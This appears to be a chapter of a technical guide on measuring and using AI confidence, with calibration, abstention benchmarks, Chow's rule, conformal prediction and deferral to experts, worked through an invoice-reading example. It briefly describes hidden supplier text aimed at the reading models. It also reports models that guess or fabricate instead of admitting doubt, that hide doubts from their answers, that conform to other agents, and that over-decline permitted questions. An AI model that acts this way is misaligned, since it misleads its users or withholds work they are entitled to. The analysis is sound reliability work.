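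The invoice team has a simpler option, because it can run both models on the same invoices and count how many of the reader's mistakes the second model misses. It should use real mistakes instead of planted ones. To find 20 of them, people would have to reread about 1,000 invoices, for $4,000. The second model will miss about one of the 20 if the failures are independent and about 18 if the same inputs fool it 90% of the time, so even this small test would tell the two cases apart. To show that the miss rate is really as low as 5%, the team would need about 60 real mistakes, and the second model would have to catch them all. Finding that many means rereading 3,000 invoices for $12,000, which is still much less than the $68,000 a month difference between the two cases. The result holds only for those two models and that mix of invoices.

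Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, as in software that lives depend on, experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence. A team can count plenty of failures in a feature that makes 200 mistakes a month, but not in one that must fail no more than once in ten million uses.

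When a team can neither count failures nor guess their rates well enough, it can still draw the tree without numbers. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this use as important as calculating probabilities. The minimal cut sets show which single events can cause the loss, even when the failure rates are unknown. For AI features, the analyst should look in particular for anything shared by the inputs to an AND gate, such as a model, a prompt, a blurred scan, or one company's servers.

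Changing what the check depends on can fix most of these. Comparing the invoice with the company's own purchase order would stop the hidden text from being a single point of failure, because the supplier didn't write the order. Adding a third model to read the same invoice wouldn't help, since the supplier could aim the text at all three. The exchange rate, however, goes wrong after the models have finished, so only a check on the final payment can catch it.

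## Telling when the feature is unsure

A rule such as "if the invoice reader is unsure, send the invoice to a clerk" needs a confidence score that software can calculate for every invoice. Almost any AI feature can supply one, but the score may greatly overstate the probability that an answer is right, or it may be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. These are separate faults, and a team has to measure both before it relies on the rule.

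One strong recent model showed the first fault much more than the second. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success and then worked on the list for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false reading. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, whereas its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

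The probabilities were still a better guide than chance to which conjectures the model would settle. It settled four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more, but only five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few, though, to measure precisely how good a guide the ratings were. High ratings often reflected a promising first step. The conjecture that the model rated highest, at 90%, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

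### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a feature's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a feature is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it marks as 90% certain are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The team sorts outputs into bands by confidence. In each band, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right. It then averages the gaps, giving bands with more outputs more weight:

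ECE = Σ (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

For the conjectures, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, where zero is perfect, so the model's probabilities were off by about 51 percentage points on average.

The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible confidence cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The conjectures scored 0.714.

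A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the invoice reader reported 98% confidence on every invoice. It is right on 98% of them, so its ECE would be zero. But right and wrong amounts would all have the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. A clerk with time to check 500 invoices would have to pick them at random and would find about ten of the month's 200 wrong amounts.

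Now suppose that the reader's confidence does vary, and that the team has people recheck a full month of invoices to see what it is worth:

| Confidence group | Average stated confidence | Invoices | Wrong amounts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99.9% | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Medium | 99% | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| Low | 95% | 500 | 120 | 24% |

The clerk who checks the 500 low-confidence invoices finds 120 wrong amounts instead of ten. Using only the three groups, the AUROC is 0.90.

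The ECE is about 0.015, which looks excellent, but the low group has a serious fault. At 95% confidence, that group should contain 25 wrong amounts, but it contains nearly five times as many. This barely raises the ECE because the group holds only 5% of the invoices. A team should therefore read the table band by band, especially when few cases are doubtful.

The team can easily repair this fault by replacing "95%" with the measured 76% and doing the same for the other groups. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes between methods that produce a confidence score and methods that correct it afterwards, and this relabelling is a simple example of correction. Relabelling brings the ECE for that month to zero and leaves the AUROC at 0.90, because the invoices stay in the same order. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. If the score is the same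 for right and wrong amounts, the team needs a different signal.

Even a good signal misses some errors. No cut-off on this score will catch the 20 wrong amounts in the high group without also sending clerks the 7,980 right ones. The 20 errors cost the company $8,000 a month, at $400 each, and the failure record should list them as errors that will get through. They are also hard to find by sampling. A random check of 400 high-confidence invoices would find one wrong amount on average, but more than a third of the time it would find none, so a sample of that size with no errors is weak evidence that the group has none.

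### Where the number comes from

The model's probabilities are the easiest signal to obtain, because it has already calculated them. A feature that picks from fixed categories, such as "invoice" or "credit note", gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A language model does the same for each *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word or number. If the model writes an amount in four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, the probability of the whole amount is their product, about 0.91.

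That figure is the probability of a particular string of characters. A model may divide its probability between "1,250.00" and "1250", which are both right, so its confidence in the amount looks lower than it is. Long answers also get low products because of their length, so teams often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that commercial providers often withhold these probabilities for their best models. It adds that models are typically well calibrated after their first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but that later training to follow instructions can make their calibration worse.

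The team can ask any model how likely it is to succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models, offers a sensible procedure. Before each task, the researchers asked the model five times for its probability of success, as a number between 0 and 1, and averaged the answers. The weakness of this method is that the reply is also generated text. As *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. The number can also change with the wording of the question.

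*Repeated sampling* replaces the question with an experiment. The team runs the reader ten times on the same invoice, with some randomness in how it picks each token, and sees how often the answers agree. A refinement called *semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose seven of the ten runs give one thousand two hundred and fifty, in three different formats, while two give 1.25 and one gives 125. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is about 0.80. H ranges from zero, when all ten runs agree, to about 2.3, when all ten differ. Grouping matters because counting the three formats as different answers could push H as high as 1.5 and overstate the doubt. A few lines of code can group amounts, but for sentences another model usually has to judge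 whether two answers mean the same thing. The main drawback is that ten runs cost ten times as much as one.

An *error predictor* is a separate model, often a small one, trained on outputs that people have marked right or wrong. For the invoice reader, it might use the token probabilities, the sharpness of the scan, and the size of the supplier's earlier bills. A bill for ten times the usual amount would then raise the estimated chance of error even if the invoice reader's own confidence was high. Marked mistakes are hard to get, since collecting 200 of them means rereading a full month of invoices, which costs $40,000.

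The last candidate is based on the input rather than the answer. The software turns each invoice into a list of numbers that summarises its layout and wording, then measures how far it is from the nearest invoices in the training data. Anything beyond a set distance counts as unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to errors. In the earlier example of familiar and unusual layouts, the reader got 110 amounts wrong on the 1,000 unusual invoices and 90 wrong on the 9,000 familiar ones. A detector that picked out every unusual layout would send clerks 890 correctly read invoices and still miss 90 errors. The reader's low-confidence group has half as many invoices and contains slightly more errors.

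A team can combine these signals, for instance by feeding the distance and the token probabilities into an error predictor. To choose among them, it needs to test each one on the same marked invoices. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score for each example and a judgement of whether the output was right. Most benchmarks already supply both, but researchers who don't specialise in calibration seldom report it, so a team that buys a model will probably have to measure its calibration.

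### What models do when they can decline

Some teams skip the number and let the model say "I don't know", which is called *abstention*. The share of cases the feature still handles is its *coverage*. Results from late 2026 show why a team needs both figures.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked five current models 1,800 four-option multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times under each of two sets of instructions. One set required a choice, and the other allowed the model to decline if it had too little information.

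| Model | Right when it had to choose | Declined when it could | Right among the answers it then gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

Every model was more accurate on the questions it answered voluntarily, so declining was a useful sign that its answer was more likely to be wrong. Astra got 98.4% of its answers right but answered only 3.6% of the questions. When it was required to answer, it was right on about half of the questions it would otherwise have declined, compared with a quarter for guessing, so it had been withholding a good deal of usable knowledge. Some of the caution was appropriate, since the later questions covered events after the models' knowledge cutoff. Terra was not cautious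 enough. It answered ten times as many questions as Astra and got nearly half of them wrong.

A buyer who looked only at the last column would choose Astra and might end up with a feature that passes almost everything to staff. If the feature only answers "I don't know", without a score, the model also determines the cut-off, and the team can shift it only by changing the instructions. With a numerical score, the team can set the cut-off based on what its own mistakes and checks cost.

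### Why models answer when they should not

Earlier models had the opposite tendency, and the reasons still matter because the same pressures apply to any new model. The broadest study is *AbstentionBench* (2025), in which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events too recent for the model to know, and many leave out a vital fact. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The model should point out that the weight is missing or ask for it.

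Most models did badly on most of the datasets. Size made almost no difference, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion. *Reasoning models* are given extra training to work through a problem at length before answering. Surprisingly, this training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average in the two reasoning models that the researchers compared with their original versions. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the fields the training was meant to improve. When the researchers deleted information needed to solve ordinary problems in these fields, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts.

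When the researchers let one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no better on one set of problems and worse on another. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detected internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to report it. For a team that can see the reasoning, these doubts may be a better signal of uncertainty than the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues caution that checking the reasoning as well as the answer also flagged more questions that the model should have answered.

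The study has two limits. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human markers 88% of the time. The models the study tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Li and colleagues found that current models decline readily when the instructions offer the option, although the researchers tested ignorance of recent facts and not false premises or missing details.

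*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to the way developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining. Guessing scores better on average however slim the chance, so a developer who trains for high scores will get a model that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, though perhaps less than it gave for a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

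Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely loses a point on average and should decline. Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing in the same way.

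The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that there is an incentive to guess. Public benchmarks are one of several influences on training. Another, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Kirichenko and colleagues offer some support for the scoring account. They examined one family of models at successive stages of training and found that correct abstention mostly rose until the last stage, when it fell. That stage rewarded answers that a program could verify. However, they studied only one family, and other features of that stage might explain the drop.

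### Errors that raise no doubt

A perfectly honest report of uncertainty would still miss some mistakes, because a system can be wrong without any sign of doubt.

The confusion over tax is an example. A reader that has learned to return the pre-tax subtotal will return it with high token probabilities and high stated confidence. Ten runs will all give the same wrong figure, so the entropy will be zero. An error predictor won't help either if the people who labeled its examples made the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training data as one cause of false statements, and note that later training removes some common misconceptions but not all.

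A misconception can even make a model more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could judge an author's age from a piece of writing. Several treated the style of a passage as evidence of who wrote it, and the models that made this mistake most severely reported confidence of 73% to 88%. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher for wrong answers. If a company using one of those five had sent the low-confidence answers to a person, it would have been checking answers that were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. The study is small and has only one item designed to separate style from age, so it doesn't justify ignoring confidence scores in general, but it is a good reason to test the score on the task where the team plans to use it.

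Confidence often falls when an invoice looks unfamiliar, but it can stay high even when the answer is wrong. The German amount 1.250,00 contains what looks like an ordinary 1.25, and a reader that has seen thousands of amounts in that style may return 1.25 with high confidence. Suppose the company takes on German suppliers who send 300 such invoices a month. If the reader misread them all this way, the high-confidence group would go from 20 wrong amounts to 320, while the average confidence in the log stayed the same. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* reports that even where a model's estimates of its own accuracy are informative on familiar material, they get worse when the material changes. So the table of three groups is evidence only about the mix of invoices behind it. The best argument for adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, despite its poor results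 on the ordinary mix, is that it could flag the German layout even when the reader's confidence is high.

### Long tasks in which every step looks fine

An AI agent can fail at a task with many steps even when no single step looks doubtful. If a task has 40 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent completes the task correctly only about 67% of the time. A rule that stops the agent when its confidence in a step falls below 95% would never apply.

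Sometimes each step works correctly and the answer is still wrong. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The search found a real document and the language model reported its contents accurately, so a confidence score for either step would have been high. Neither step checked whether the document was still in force.

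An agent's confidence signal therefore has to cover the whole task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of confidence for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They made five attempts at each task and afterwards rated their confidence that they had succeeded.

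Calibration had improved noticeably in the newer models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but on GAIA it had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. A newer agent might correctly report about 70% confidence across a set of research tasks, yet its confidence scores might be little help in finding the 30% that failed. The discrimination result matters more for a team that wants to route doubtful work to a person. The customer-service figures come from only 26 tasks. Each benchmark used a single agent design, so another design might do better.

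An error in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident, because a correct, confident answer is marked wrong. The airline benchmark in the same experiment originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, almost every agent's confidence was a better guide to success on the sound ones, and calibration improved the most. Before the invoice team concludes that the reader is overconfident, it should have a second person check the invoices where the reader was confident but its answer differed from the key.

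### Training models to admit doubt

If scoring taught models to guess, different scoring should be able to teach them to hold back. One way is to train with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected result for reporting the true probability. The simplest is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast models that make routine decisions, describes rewards of this kind as a way to build in calibration during training. Such models can then pass hard cases to a slower, more expensive model. According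 to the survey, an overconfident model fails silently on hard cases, while an underconfident one passes on easy cases unnecessarily.

Published tests suggest that developers have made progress. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on an earlier version, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best score on the current version is 67 out of 100, from Claude Fable 5.2.

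Guessing has changed even more. The test also reports how often, when a model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put this rate at 88% for Google's leading model of late 2025. The rate for the current Gemini 4 Carbon is 4%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop. The test measures finished models, so it cannot show which training methods were responsible.

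A low rate of guessing also doesn't prove that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%, but a model can reach such a figure by declining nearly everything. A model also doesn't need to decline often to get the top overall score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads because it gets more questions right. It answered 79% correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right.

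A new version of a model can also be worse at abstaining when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A customer who switched to it would see accuracy rise and might not notice the increase in confident mistakes. The invoice team would need to rebuild its table of confidence groups for each new version of the model before relying on the old cut-off.

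## Deciding when the feature should hold back

Once the invoice reader has a confidence score, its team must choose a cut-off. A wrong payment costs $400 on average and a check costs $4. If p is the chance that an amount is wrong, paying without a check costs p × $400 on average, so the reader should hold an invoice back when

p × $400 > $4

which means whenever the chance of error is above 1%.

This is *Chow's rule*. It takes its usual form from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), although Chow had derived an earlier version in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. The general formula also allows for a cost of being right:

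limit = (cost of holding back − cost of being right) ÷ (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

A correct payment costs nothing extra, so the invoice reader's limit is 4/400, or 1%. Chow proved that if the probabilities are accurate, no other rule with the same error rate holds back fewer cases.

The team can apply the rule to the three confidence groups it measured:

| Confidence group | Invoices | Chance of error | Average loss per unchecked invoice | Cost of checking none | Cost of checking all |
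|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 0.25% | $1 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 4% | $16 | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Low | 500 | 24% | $96 | $48,000 | $2,000 |

Under Chow's rule, clerks check only the medium and low groups. Their 2,000 checks cost $8,000 and the 20 errors in the high group cost another $8,000. If the clerks catch every error, the total is $16,000 a month, compared with $80,000 for automating everything and $40,000 for checking everything.

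These figures use measured error rates. If the team relied on the reader's stated confidence instead, the medium group, at 99%, would appear to be exactly at the limit, and the team might decide not to check it. The measured rates don't have to be precise, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the limit a case falls. The decision is the same whether the high group's error rate is 0.25% or 0.8%.

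The $400 is also an average. If a mistake on a small stationery bill costs $40, the limit for that bill is 10%, and even a medium-confidence amount can go through. If a mistake on a building contractor's bill costs $10,000, the limit is 0.04%, and a clerk should check the bill even when it falls in the high group. A team that knows the size of each bill should therefore set the cut-off according to that size.

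### Trading coverage for accuracy

Many teams can't quantify how bad a mistake would be. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot, for which it is hard to say how much harm a wrong decision or an unnecessary handover to the driver would do. These teams can still plot a *risk–coverage curve*, which shows how the error rate among the cases the feature handles changes with coverage, the share of cases it handles. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this trade-off. Engineers call the general approach of letting a feature hold back on some cases *selective prediction*.

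The invoice reader's curve has three measured points:

| Groups that clerks check | Coverage | Share wrong among automatic payments | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | $80,000 |
| Low | 95% | 0.84% | $34,000 |
| Low and medium | 80% | 0.25% | $16,000 |

Each further error takes more checks to find. In the low group, clerks find one error for about every four invoices they check. In the medium group they need 25 checks to find one, and in the high group they would need 400. Because a wrong payment costs as much as 100 checks, the team should stop before the high group. Chow observed the same pattern in practice and wrote that "excessive rejection is generally required to reduce residual errors". El-Yaniv and Wiener proved an extreme version of this. Even some simple classifiers can, in unfavourable cases, guarantee no errors only by declining every input.

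When the target is less extreme, a network can meet it and still handle most inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong. They set a maximum error rate of 1%, and their method chose a cut-off that should meet it with 99.9% probability. On new photographs, the network handled 79% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a maximum of 5%, it handled 96%.

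*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve without knowing the costs. A team can set a maximum error rate and find the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and find the lowest error rate. If the invoice team's clerks have time for only 500 checks a month, for instance, coverage has to be at least 95%, and the lowest available error rate is 0.84%.

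A team that does know its costs should use them, because a target error rate can mislead. Suppose the invoice team sets its maximum error rate at Chow's limit of 1%. Paying both the high and medium groups automatically meets that target, at 0.84%, but costs $34,000 instead of $16,000. Chow's limit applies to each invoice, but the team's target applies to the average over all automatic payments, so the many safe invoices in the high group offset the 4% error rate in the medium group.

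### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer. It suits the invoice reader's second job, matching an invoice to a supplier's account. Suppose the team wants the right supplier to be on the list 99% of the time:

1. It collects 999 past invoices that the model did not train on and that have a known supplier.
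2. For each one, it calculates a score for the correct supplier, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave that supplier. A high score means that the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 990th as the cut-off. In general, with n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
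4. For each new invoice, it lists every supplier whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 990th score is 0.93, the list contains every supplier that the model gives at least a 7% probability. The payment can go ahead if the list has one name, but a clerk decides if it has two suppliers called Miller.

The guarantee depends on the new invoice being *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that all 1,000 invoices were equally likely to arrive in any order. The correct supplier's score on the new invoice is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the correct supplier is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are not calibrated, but a bad model produces longer lists.

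Researchers call the share of lists that contain the right answer "coverage". We call it the *hit rate* here to avoid confusing it with the share of cases that a feature handles itself.

The 99% hit rate is an average over all invoices. If 90% of invoices have familiar layouts and 10% have unusual ones, the lists could be right every time on the familiar layouts and only 90% of the time on the unusual ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns about this imbalance, and also that an unlucky batch of past cases can produce a cut-off that performs badly on nearly all future cases.

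The average hit rate can't be refined into an exact guarantee for each invoice, because such guarantees are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise, as Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). But a team can get a guarantee for a large group that it defines in advance. For example, the invoice team could use past invoices with unusual layouts to calculate a separate cut-off for that group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a method for guarantees that fall between the overall average and the individual case. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software for measuring how much the hit rate varies between cases.

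The 99% also doesn't apply specifically to the payments that go ahead without a clerk. If only 20% of the lists had a single name and all the misses were among those lists, 5% of the automatic payments would go to the wrong supplier.

### Guarantees for language models

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants one answer or an honest refusal, not a list. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) therefore presents a method that limits the error rate among the answers the model gives. The method works with any uncertainty score. A team using it marks a set of past answers as right or wrong and fixes several candidate cut-offs before looking at the results. For each cut-off, the team calculates an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers. It then picks the cut-off that accepts the most answers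 while keeping the bound below the limit.

Suppose the invoice team wants to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of automatic payments have the wrong amount. It can accept the high group, the high and medium groups, or everything. Clopper–Pearson, an exact formula for proportions, gives an upper bound of about 0.40% for the high group alone and 1.07% for the high and medium groups together. The observed rate for those two groups was 0.84%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 1%. Under this method, the team therefore accepts only the high group.

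Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(K/δ) ÷ 2n)

K is the number of candidate cut-offs, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of accepted answers. For the high group, the square root adds 1.6 percentage points, so the bound is 1.85% and even this group fails. Under this method, the target would then count as unattainable. When errors are rare, the exact formula is worth the extra calculation.

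In tests on seven language models, the method kept error rates within the chosen limits on both multiple-choice and open questions. But such a guarantee doesn't make a model knowledgeable. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of declining on six datasets. Its own method did best, but on average 25.0% of the answers it gave were still wrong.

Deciding when to hold back is harder with long answers, because one paragraph can contain both true and false statements. Some conformal methods split the answer into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones. The remaining text may read badly, so a language model often rewrites it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that this rewriting can introduce new false claims. Its method favours whole answers that are more likely to be reliable, instead of editing them afterwards.

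### When the guarantee stops applying

All these guarantees require future cases to be exchangeable with the past cases the team used to set the cut-off. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) advises against quoting a guarantee without stating that condition. This is good advice for a failure record too, because a manager who reads "at most 1% wrong" will probably assume the limit is permanent.

A team can break the condition without changing the questions or the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that companies often adjust after release. One was *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other was *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. They tested eight small language models on difficult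 multiple-choice questions, with a target hit rate of 90%. When they used the models under the same settings as when they set the cut-off, the average hit rate was 90.2%. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised the hit rate, so a team can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. Instead, the team can calculate a cut-off for each combination of settings it might use and apply the most cautious one. This preserves the guarantee, but the longer lists make more work for clerks.

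Connecting a model to other AI agents can also invalidate its cut-off. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined models whose cut-offs came from tests in which they answered alone. When a model could read other agents' answers, it tended to conform to them, and the guarantee failed even though the question was the same. An attacker who controls one of the agents can exploit this.

The most familiar problem is a change in the inputs. Suppose a new supplier sends the company 100 invoices a month in a layout that the reader always misreads with high confidence. If these replace 100 invoices that it used to read correctly, the high group still has 8,000 invoices but now contains 120 wrong amounts instead of 20, which raises its error rate from 0.25% to 1.5%. The wrong payments now cost $48,000 a month and the checks still cost $8,000. The total of $56,000 is more than the $40,000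 it would cost to check every invoice.

The team gets no warning, because the average confidence in the high group is still 99.9%, coverage is still 80%, and the clerks still receive 2,000 invoices and find about 180 errors. The expected loss on an average invoice in the high group is now $6, so under Chow's rule the group should go to the clerks, but the team is still using last month's error rates.

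### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty every time the feature holds back, but the quality of the check that follows can depend on the case and on who does it. In *learning to defer*, the system also learns where the people or backup systems that receive its doubtful cases are weak. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed this approach and found that it could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, even when the people involved were inconsistent.

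The principle is to estimate the full cost of each option and choose the cheapest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines that cost as the expected loss from the expert's mistakes plus a fee for consulting the expert. Consider an invoice in the German number format, which the reader has a 4% chance of misreading:

| Who decides | Chance of error | Expected loss from errors | Fee | Total |
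|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 4% | $16 | $0 | $16 |
| A clerk who doesn't know the format | 5% | $20 | $4 | $24 |
| An accountant who does | 0.5% | $2 | $10 | $12 |

The accountant is the best choice. If she is away, the company should keep the reader's answer, because the clerk is more likely to add a mistake than to fix one. Under Chow's rule with a flat $4 cost, the clerk would get the invoice.

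The team can also train the model and the rule for handing cases to an expert together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a training objective that, with enough data, leads to the best division of work between a model and one expert. The model can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

The main obstacle is data, because to fill in the table the invoice team would need records of how the reader, the clerk and the accountant each did on similar invoices. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that experts differ and that the same person may decide similar cases differently on different days, so a handful of records per person isn't enough. The accountant also has limited time, and sending her every difficult invoice will create a queue. For a small team, a simple written rule,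 such as "German formats go to the accountant", may provide most of the benefit.

### The cost of too much caution

Of the 2,000 invoices that the clerks check each month, 1,820 are correct, and confirming them costs $7,280. That figure covers only the clerks' time, and a team that leaves out the cost of delay will set its cut-off too cautiously. Suppose that waiting for a check also loses an average of $16 per invoice in early-payment discounts. Holding back an invoice then costs $20, Chow's limit rises to 5%, and the medium group should go through unchecked. Checking only the low group would cost $42,000 a month, compared with $48,000 for checking both.

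The downside of holding back depends on what people do when they get no answer. They might phone an agent, which costs money, or give up, which is harder to measure. A feature that declines most questions, as GPT-6-Astra did in the test on recent financial events, may be accurate and still not be worth running.

Too much caution is easier to correct when the cut-off for declining is outside the model. Developers can instead train a model to decline, but the share of questions it answers is then fixed once training ends. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches when they answered the same share of questions. Models trained to decline had done better mainly because the training improved their answers. When the external cut-off used a strong confidence signal, the two approaches were about equally good at recognising which questions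 to decline. The paper's method, TAPS, keeps the share of questions answered adjustable. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, its average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three training methods. This suggests that a team loses little by keeping the cut-off adjustable, although the tests covered only short factual questions. A model that is rewarded too much for refusing during training may also start to refuse indiscriminately.

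### Who bears the errors and the delays

Holding back can improve a feature's average accuracy while leaving some people worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the models declined more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but it rose less or fell for the group with the lowest accuracy.

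On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers raised the confidence cut-off until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

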